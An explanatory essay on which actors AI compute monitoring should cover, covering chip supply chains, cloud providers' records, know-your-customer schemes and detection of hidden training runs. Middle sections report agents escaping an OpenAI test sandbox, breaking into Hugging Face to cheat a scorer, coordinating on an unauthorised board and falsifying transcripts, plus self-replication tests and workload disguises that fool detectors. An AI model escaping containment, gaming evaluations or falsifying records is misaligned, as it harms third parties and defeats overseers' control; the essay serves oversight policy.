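# Which actors and sites AI compute monitoring should cover beyond the developer

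## What is compute monitoring, and who handles AI compute?

Compute monitoring means observing the chips, data centres and computing services behind AI systems so that an authority can tell whether people are following the rules on AI. In this field, "compute" means both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. The observer may be a national regulator, an inspectorate under a treaty, or a cloud company that keeps records because the law requires it to. The evidence includes customer invoices, electricity meter readings and satellite photographs.

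The EU's AI Act, for example, puts its duties for the largest models on the developer, the organisation that trains the model. But most developers train on machines they don't own. An AI chip passes through half a dozen firms or more before a developer runs anything on it, and each firm has information the others lack. Whether monitoring should cover only the developer, or also those firms and unreported data centres, depends a good deal on who holds the chip at each point and what they can see.

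### Monitoring, verification and control

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty proposed mechanisms by function. Monitoring detects how people are using compute, verification proves that a claim of compliance is true, and enforcement constrains or penalises violators. Suppose a developer rents a cluster, a set of AI chips with links fast enough to work on one task, and declares that its training run stayed under a legal limit. The cloud provider's log of chip-hours is monitoring, checking that the log is undoctored and matches the declaration is verification, and cutting off the developer's access is enforcement. A regulator can easily end up with the log but no way to verify it or enforce the limit.

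Arms control has long distinguished monitoring from verification. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a judgment on compliance, which political leaders make. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe a case in which monitoring succeeded but compliance remained in dispute. In the early 1980s, the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this radar met neither condition. Nobody disputed that the radar existed, but Moscow argued that it was for tracking objects in space and offered a definition of "periphery" that fit its location. The dispute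 continued until the Soviet Union admitted the violation.

Writers on AI mostly use "verification" in a more technical sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean checking that all parties follow agreed rules. In practice, it matters most that the check doesn't rely on the word of the party making the claim. The political decision about how to respond to a failed check comes afterwards.

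The line between monitoring and verification is somewhat unclear. Ansari treats know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who is renting its machines and why, as monitoring. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats the same identity checks as verification. Both are defensible, since a provider that asks for a passport is both collecting a record and testing a claim.

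### One chip, many hands

An AI chip is a processor built for large-scale AI work, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain as design, fabrication and testing, followed by distribution to data centres and then use.

Nvidia designs the H100 but does not manufacture it. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer (a "foundry"), etches the design into silicon. Memory makers such as SK Hynix supply stacks of fast memory, and a packager bonds these and the processor into a single module. The foundry and the packager work to order, and Nvidia owns the finished part. These firms know how many chips exist, but there is no workload (a program running on a cluster) for them to know about, because at this stage the chips are only run for testing.

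The first sale is often not to the company that will use the chip. Designers like Nvidia can sell to a server builder, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. The builder mounts the chips in servers, with eight in a standard H100 server, and sells the servers on, sometimes through a distributor. Each seller knows its own customer but may know nothing about later buyers. Epoch AI also notes that weeks or months can pass between delivery and the day a cluster starts working, and during that time the chip has an owner but no real operator.

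Once the server reaches a data centre, one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third, the operator, may run them. The operator is the first party in the chain that can see what the chips do. H100s already have counters for operations, memory accesses and power draw, as Ansari points out, and software on the server can read them.

If the operator is a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, it has only partial information about the workload. Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model to answer users) and to add up how much compute the job used. They don't show what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Checking those things requires access to the customer's code and data, which the developer has,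 even though it often owns none of the hardware.

### Who owns what

The common arrangements differ mainly in how they divide those roles.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Operator | Who knows the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | Developer or its parent, sometimes with outside investors | Developer or its parent | Developer |
| Colocation (renting space and power in someone else's building) | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant; the landlord sees power draw and little else |
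| Hyperscale cloud | One of the giant technology companies | The same company | Customer in full, provider in outline |
| Neocloud (a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI chips) | Neocloud | Neocloud | Customer in full, neocloud in outline |
| Resale of rented capacity | Original provider | Usually the original provider | End customer in full; the original provider may know only the reseller's name |

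Frontier AI developers usually rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist AI cloud provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google. Most AI compute belongs to the "hyperscalers", the handful of companies with very large data-centre fleets. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

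Real companies don't always fit a single row of the table. Meta is a hyperscaler with no cloud division, and it rents capacity from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, so a developer can be two contracts away from the firm that holds the chips. SpaceX, which acquired the developer xAI and its data centres, now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors in AI.

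It can be hard to identify who owns a site. Before the acquisition, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute, but outside parties co-owned some of its sites. Co-owners typically hold a site through a joint venture or a company set up to own that one asset. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally for this reason, but anyone keeping a legal register would have to decide exactly whom to list as the owner.

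In-house use raises a different difficulty because no outside customer appears in the records when a company's own lab trains a model. Google, for example, rents out much of its compute or uses it for products such as search, and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, gets only a share. Heim and colleagues prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud" partly because of cases like this. Their term covers a firm that supplies only itself, so a company can't avoid a rule by labelling a training run as internal.

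### Why hardware is a point of oversight

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better target for regulators to monitor than data, algorithms or finished models, because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives the same four reasons and adds a fifth, that compute is necessary. The amount used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so developers can't simply do without it.

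Large-scale AI compute is *detectable* because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. The number must be higher now, given that OpenAI alone reported using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but such buildings are still easy to spot. Sastry and colleagues also list exceptions. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Most large data centres house ordinary servers, so a satellite image of one is weak evidence of AI work, and finding the building doesn't identify the models inside.

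Compute is *excludable* because two users can't have the same second of the same chip, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Ideas aren't excludable in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Excludability helps more with controlling compute than with monitoring it. It also makes compute politically contested, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board observes, because some states already use it to deny chips to others.

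Compute is quantifiable in that inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. From a cluster's capacity, they can work out what its owner could have trained there, but not what the owner did train. Sastry and colleagues call computing power easy to measure, report and verify, which is too strong if it means the compute that went into a given model. They themselves distinguish a cluster's capacity from a system's training compute, and say that measures of training compute are not fully standardized. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical checks.

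TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so a monitoring scheme would need the cooperation of only a few companies at the manufacturing stage.

These are all properties of hardware, and a developer that rents compute has no hardware of its own to detect, unplug or count. That is a fairly good reason to look beyond the developer, though how far to look is a separate question.

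### Measuring compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a computing job. The similar-looking term FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. The conversion is rough because, as Epoch AI warns, a single speed figure leaves out chips' different strengths and weaknesses.

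US export controls rate individual chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Multiplying by bit length accounts for the fact that chips can do more operations per second when each is less precise. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, and its TPP is about 15,800 in both cases.

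The next example is a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to notify the government. A chip in a real run falls well short of its peak because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips, so the calculation uses 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s for each H100, about 40% of its 16-bit peak.

- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
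- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 90 days ≈ 32,000 chips

The number of chips the developer needs depends on how fast each chip runs and how much time is available. It needs about 43,000 chips at 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, but only 16,000 at the original speed if it has 180 days. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to the Nvidia figure that Sastry and colleagues use, so 32,000 chips need about 41 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling.

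A facility with 32,000 chips is large, but it is a small part of what the leading companies now have. In February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues published, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's median estimate (90% interval about 1.25 to 2.2 million), enough for more than fifty 10^26-operation runs at once. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at 15 million, of which 32,000 chips are about 0.2%.

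The chips used for a large training run do not have to be in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a process that would exempt a data centre from further monitoring once inspections had confirmed that its chips were too few, or of the wrong type, for a large run. The paper notes that this exemption has a weakness, because progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, may make small clusters useful in combination.

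### Four circles of coverage

Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking large-scale AI compute into checking whether declared uses are true and checking for undeclared uses. An undeclared run can take place in a known data centre whose operator hasn't accounted for all its chips, or it can use a site or a scattered collection of chips that the authorities don't know about. Combined with the series of actors who handle compute, this division gives four possible scopes for monitoring.

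The developer can describe the workload completely but also has the most to gain from describing it falsely. Operators of rented compute include hyperscale clouds, neoclouds, resellers and, less directly, colocation landlords. They keep their own records of the developer's activity, but only in outline. Companies in the chip supply chain, including designers, foundries, memory makers, packagers, server builders and distributors, don't see workloads, but they can report how many chips there are to account for and who first bought them. Nobody at an undeclared site will file a report, so an authority has to look for outside signs such as heat and power demand, or for a gap between the number of chips produced and the number declared.

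## What does oversight of developers alone miss?

Lawmakers have so far focused almost entirely on developers. None of the main frontier AI laws and pledges clearly imposes a duty on companies that only supply computing power. Export controls and cloud rules do cover these companies, but they come from a different branch of law.

### Who the current rules bind

The EU's AI Act binds "providers" of general-purpose models, the companies that develop such a model, or have one developed, and put it on the market. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act also makes the provider responsible for securing the physical infrastructure behind the largest models, even if the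 provider rents the building and all the hardware in it.

DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies from 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developer registration starting in November 2026. Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* appeared, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists it with the California and New York laws. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, but SB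 53 has no such requirement.

The proposed federal law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where, as Saxena reported in September, its sponsor Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
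- A *large* one also has, with its affiliates, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- For a *very large* one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

Under the bill, large developers would publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly outside audit. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's other lead sponsor, very large developers would also need a licensed independent verifier, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The bill defines 22 terms, but it has no definition for cloud providers, data-centre operators or any other suppliers of compute. A cloud company that trains no frontier model of its own would apparently have nothing to file.

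Voluntary pledges also focus on the developer. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that the companies will police themselves. Nvidia designs chips, but the commitments cover each company's own governance and don't include reporting who buys those chips. Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would work inside the developer, where they could see a great deal, but they would have no view of activity elsewhere.

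### Checking the developer's own account

Rules on AI developers depend mostly on facts that the developers supply, including the compute figures used to decide who is covered. Heim and colleagues argue that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report, and that compute providers can check these reports because they bill for the same work. Governments already use private companies in this way, with airlines verifying passengers' identities and banks keeping records and acting against money laundering. Heim and colleagues want duties on compute providers to complement rules on developers.

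The argument assumes that developers' accounts are sometimes wrong and that someone else holds a record that would expose the error. An account can be wrong even when the developer is honest. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that takes many steps with software tools, without a person directing each one.) Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some of the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the record showed a different command from the one they ran. A developer could pass on such a record without knowing it was false.

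The best argument for overseeing only developers is that an auditor or embedded evaluator learns far more than a cloud provider can, which is mostly true. For instance, a cloud bill won't show a falsified command.

But an evaluator depends on the host for access, as the same investigation shows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing without explanation. METR also acknowledged that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its editing decisions. According to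 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of agent misbehaviour at major developers and wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones.

A provider's records would help such an evaluator check whether the developer has shown everything. If a cloud company billed for three million chip-days and the runs on the evaluator's list add up to two million, the remaining million need an explanation. This supports extending coverage to the second circle, the operators of rented compute, to check quantities. The check works less well where the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google, or close commercial partners, because the provider's records are then not very independent.

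### Developers who never file

New York's register and the tiers of the FRONTIER Act both depend on a company recognising that it has crossed the threshold and coming forward. If it doesn't, there is no framework to audit and no office in which to embed an evaluator. Its suppliers may be the only outsiders able to notice that it has crossed the threshold.

Few companies can train frontier models, and the commercial ones in open economies are probably hard to miss. A start-up that can pay for 32,000 H100s has investors, and usually a product it wants people to know about. A secret government programme, or a company under export restrictions that rents its chips abroad, could much more easily go unnoticed.

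Even when a developer is known, it may have models it has not declared. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype, comparable in scale to the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and the company never intended to release it. OpenAI was well known, but following its product launches would not have revealed this model. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use as well, but the authority would still rely on developers to report them.

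This argument supports the widest monitoring. If a developer that doesn't report rents its chips, its cloud provider's records (the second circle) are enough. If it owns them, no cloud provider has records of their use, so an authority needs sales and production figures from the chip supply chain (the third circle) or a way to find the site itself (the fourth). One country also can't close the gap alone. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could move to jurisdictions with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt the same scheme.

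### Copies of the weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and others try to keep them secret but could have them stolen. Either way, the copy runs on machines the developer doesn't control, and the developer's logs and safety filters don't cover it.

Hugging Face made legitimate use of this property after the July attack. It first tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines, so that no stolen credentials or attack data would leave the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company couldn't tell at that stage whether the attacker was using a commercial service with its safeguards bypassed or an open model.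 If it was an open model, asking its developer for usage logs would not have helped.

Rules that apply only to developers cover the theft of a model's weights but not the thief's later use of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report. But a thief who only runs the model wouldn't be a "frontier developer", because they haven't trained a model.

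Compute monitoring would usually miss the thief too, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, fill a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold the model, and two standard eight-chip servers can run it. Those servers have 16 chips in total, while a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000. A cloud company could perhaps identify a customer that small running a stolen model, but only by examining the customer's files, and most people who run open models are doing nothing wrong.

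So this argument supports monitoring beyond the developer only for large operations, such as a group running thousands of copies of a stolen model at once. Such a group would show up as a large customer of a cloud company or as the owner of many chips. For a single copy running on two servers, preventing theft of the weights seems much more useful than monitoring the world's servers afterwards.

### Agents on other people's machines

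Finally, oversight of developers alone may miss AI agents that leave the developer's systems and act on, or acquire, computing power elsewhere. This was mostly hypothetical until mid-2026, when the Hugging Face incident provided a real case, though a rather awkward one for advocates of compute monitoring.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could cheat it. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

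Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had the earliest warnings. By OpenAI's account, one of its internal teams saw agents reach the internet without permission around 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and made repairs. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

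Hugging Face's own security monitoring detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, and the company disclosed it on the 16th without knowing whose model was responsible. On the 17th OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to investigate what seemed to be a separate problem.

The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents were using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account. Hugging Face had also recovered logs from an outside sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, which the agents had used as a base. It used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The sandbox belonged to a customer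 of Modal Labs, a New York cloud platform. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet, and that the agents had not breached Modal's own platform.

Compute monitoring would not have caught this. The agents were running on OpenAI's computing power, in tests that OpenAI had started, so neither a chip count nor a log of chip-hours would have looked wrong. A know-your-customer check at Modal would have found only the outside sandbox's legitimate customer, because the agents broke into the sandbox instead of renting it.

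The incident does support a narrower duty on operators to keep security logs and share them quickly. Heim and colleagues list tracing responsibility after an incident among the benefits of provider record-keeping, and outside records served that purpose here. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to report would fall on the developer, which in this case didn't know until 20 July that its agents might be involved. Hugging Face also had to retrieve the sandbox logs itself while fighting off the attack, and the two companies then cooperated by choice. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) predicts that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would cause an international crisis. Voluntary sharing of logs would be hard to count on in that situation.

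An agent might also obtain computing power by renting it. In *RepliBench* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested the separate skills a model would need to copy itself: obtaining money and computing power, getting its weights out, installing itself on new machines and staying there. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks with ten attempts at each task, and on 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. The models could start up machines at cloud providers, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer checks and set up lasting copies. The researchers concluded that none of the five was yet a credible threat.

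That is direct evidence that identity checks at cloud companies hinder agents. I wouldn't rely on it too heavily, since all five models are several generations old. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives success rates on its self-replication tests of about 5% for models in 2023 and about 60% in 2025. The July agents also got around identity checks by using existing customers' credentials, which a check at sign-up can't prevent.

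### Looking for escaped agents from outside

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect an AI system beyond human control from open sources, such as public internet records and the transcripts that users post. It draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety, and was finished in June, a few weeks before the attack. It concludes that detection is partly feasible and identifies 12 kinds of trace, but the researchers had no confirmed incident to test these against.

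The July incident offers a rough test of these signs. One of those that their interviewees trusted most was a mismatch between skill and goal, such as the methods of a state intelligence service used for something trivial. The incident fits that description closely, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to learn how a test was marked. The infrastructure sign that Bollinger and colleagues trusted most would have worked less well. They point out that a capable agent must send its reasoning steps to one of the few cloud providers that run frontier models, and they propose watching the traffic to those providers. But the July agents' models ran inside OpenAI, so an outside observer of that traffic would have had little to see.

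The paper also gives different impressions of how much outsiders can do alone. Its summary presents the main detection methods as workable with existing open-source techniques and without help from AI developers. But its table rates the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections, or an agent's spread across infrastructure, as low from open sources and high with regulatory access. Elsewhere, the paper says that many of the most telling traces are private, and that open sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

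The table is the more believable of the two, and it points to the second circle, because the companies that hold those private traces are mostly cloud providers and firms that sell access to models. Chip makers could add little about an agent that borrows machines someone else has already bought. An agent running entirely on private hardware, with its own copy of the weights, is a problem for the fourth circle, where Bollinger and colleagues expect outsiders to have the least evidence.

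## What can cloud providers see and report?

Extending monitoring from developers to cloud providers is useful only if the providers' records are good. Providers keep these records mainly to bill customers, plan capacity and find faulty hardware.

### Records that providers already hold

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers, held six interviews with commercial providers, and sorted the available data into five kinds.

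| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by slowing its own work |
| Server | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Partly, by slowing its own work |
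| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Nothing to distort |

Billing data is the most reliable information a provider has. A customer can register under a false name, but it can't pay for 3,000 chips and use 32,000, because the provider assigns the machines. The customer's order also specifies how the chips are networked, and the provider can measure how much data enters and leaves the cluster.

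Providers don't normally inspect code, training data or model weights. A provider that controls the hardware could often break into an ordinary rented machine, but doing so would destroy the privacy it sells. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data even while the chip is working on it, so that the provider can't look. A provider's records also don't show the customer's purpose. The provider can ask for a statement of purpose, but it has little to check the answer against.

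### From managed service to leased building

A cloud provider sees the most when it runs the software itself. If a customer uploads a dataset to the provider's own training tool, the provider knows that the job is training and roughly how large it is. On a rented cluster that the provider manages, it can't see the job itself but can still read the chips' built-in counters for power, temperature and memory use.

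With bare-metal rental, the customer gets the whole server and installs its own operating system. The provider keeps the billing records, the power supply and the network switches, but the customer controls the software that normally reads the counters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests how much those counters reveal, and it assumes that a cloud tenant does not control the host's operating system. That assumption is fair for a managed cluster but poor for bare metal, where the provider would need a separate management channel to get trustworthy readings.

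A company that only leases out the building can see the building's electricity use, its cooling load and who comes in. From 41 megawatts of demand, it could work out that its tenant has at most about 32,000 H100s, though the tenant might just as well be running ordinary web servers. The tenant operates the computers and holds the detailed records, so a duty on "cloud providers" that left out such tenants would not cover those records.

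### Four roles, and a separate duty to report

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. As a securer, a provider might have to meet a stricter security standard before renting out a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues think current protection stops most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

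As a record keeper, a cloud provider would store each large customer's chip-hours for a set period, so that investigators could later trace a harmful model to whoever trained it. This takes little more than keeping files that already exist. Verifying what customers say about their training takes more work. If a customer claimed to have trained several small models, each below a legal limit, rather than one large model above it, the provider would compare that claim with how the customer grouped and used its chips.

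A cloud provider acting as an enforcer might refuse to switch on a cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government of its training run. The provider can easily close a customer's account, but it can't currently block one particular model because it can't tell which model is running. It still has more control than a chip seller. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that export rules govern a chip's first destination but give no direct control over where it goes afterwards.

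Reporting to the government is a separate duty from keeping records. A provider can keep records for years and hand them over only under a warrant, which Heim and colleagues think will often be the right arrangement. They would reserve automatic reports for cases such as a very large training run. Lawmakers could therefore require good records without making providers send the government a constant stream of commercial data.

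### A know-your-customer scheme in practice

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), written for the US government, describes how identity checks and reporting could work together, modeled on bank rules against money laundering. RASA, a bill before Congress in May 2026, could lead to a related duty to verify buyers and end users, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

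The government would first set a threshold in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time. The threshold would be reviewed regularly and moved up or down. Most customers buying that much compute negotiate with a sales team, so the provider could check them before signing. For the rest, the provider would keep a running total of chip-hours and convert it into FLOP, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without completing the check would lose access.

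A threshold of 10^26 FLOP equals about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. At that rate, a customer with 32,000 H100s would pass the first warning on day 45 and the second on day 72. If the provider instead assumed full speed, it would count the customer as reaching the threshold on about day 37. Egan and Heim call the total "easily identifiable", but this is less true of operations than of hours, so lawmakers would have to choose a rate for converting hours to operations.

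For the check, the customer company supplies proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of its directors. Anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, or exercises substantial control over it, gives a name, nationality, home address and identity number. The provider compares all this with government registers, asks in general terms what the computing is for, and looks into anyone to whom the customer sublets its chips. Afterwards it watches for changes, such as usage that looks like training from a customer that said it would deploy a model.

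The provider reports only customers who match a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Possible grounds include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, having strong ties to a country of concern or unexplained funding, or requesting far more compute than the leading models need. For other customers, the provider keeps records but reports nothing. A respectable domestic company could therefore pass every check, train a frontier model and never appear in a government register, unless the profile covered such cases. For finding developers who fail to file, the reporting rule matters more than the identity check.

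Customers below the threshold face no identity check under this scheme, although the provider still counts their hours. Egan and Heim accept that this misses some dangerous models that need little compute, including specialised ones with uses in biochemical weapons. Sastry and colleagues also stress that compute reporting depends on compute being a reasonable proxy for risk. Egan and Heim also raise the option of a two-level scheme, in which providers would run a light identity check on all cloud customers and fully investigate only the largest.

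The running total also overstates training, so it is only an upper limit. Egan and Heim estimate that experiments and false starts can bring a developer's total to two to four times the compute of the final run. A company that serves a popular model to the public would use up its allowance without training anything.

Banking history suggests that enforcement will matter too. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules for more than a decade, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

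### Can coarse data identify a training run?

In 2024, Heim and colleagues could say that a customer who ordered tens of thousands of networked chips probably meant to train a large model. That conclusion is weaker now that companies also use huge numbers of chips for inference (running finished models). A provider therefore needs some way to tell training from inference.

Training and inference leave different physical traces. In training, the chips work roughly in step as they process a batch of data, work backwards through the model to calculate corrections, and update the weights, so their power peaks coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that operators could safely add only about 3% more equipment to a power supply serving training, against 21% for inference.

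Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the chips' built-in counters once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop card to the B200. The runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and physics simulation. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

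Even with a 3% false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if training jobs are rare. Suppose a provider has ten large training jobs and 1,000 other large jobs. At these rates, it would flag all ten training jobs and about 31 of the others, so about three in four alarms would be false. The provider could demand more evidence before raising an alarm, or combine readings over weeks, since the classifier judges windows of only 30 seconds. But combining readings may not help if a particular kind of inference looks like training, because it will probably look that way in every window.

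Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. Some slowed the chips down, and others hid short bursts of training among long stretches of inference. When they held one family back and trained the classifier on the rest, it caught 95.2% of the held-back disguises on average. Detection fell to 43–87% when the attacker had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was the easiest to catch, at 99.6% or better. However, the largest group had eight chips, while a frontier run has tens of thousands.

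Finer measurements can make up for fewer kinds of data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, they separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. Ansari's claim that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation now seems too pessimistic for a fast probe on a single chip, but it may well hold for the slower meters that most operators have.

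Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect in both experiments. LoRA adjusts an existing model by training a small set of extra parameters, and "diluted" means that the operator hides those updates among ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp caught it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during each update. The disguises they tried reduced training speed by 28–69%. LoRA is also a poor way to train a frontier model from scratch, so this disguise isn't much use for the runs that regulators care about most.

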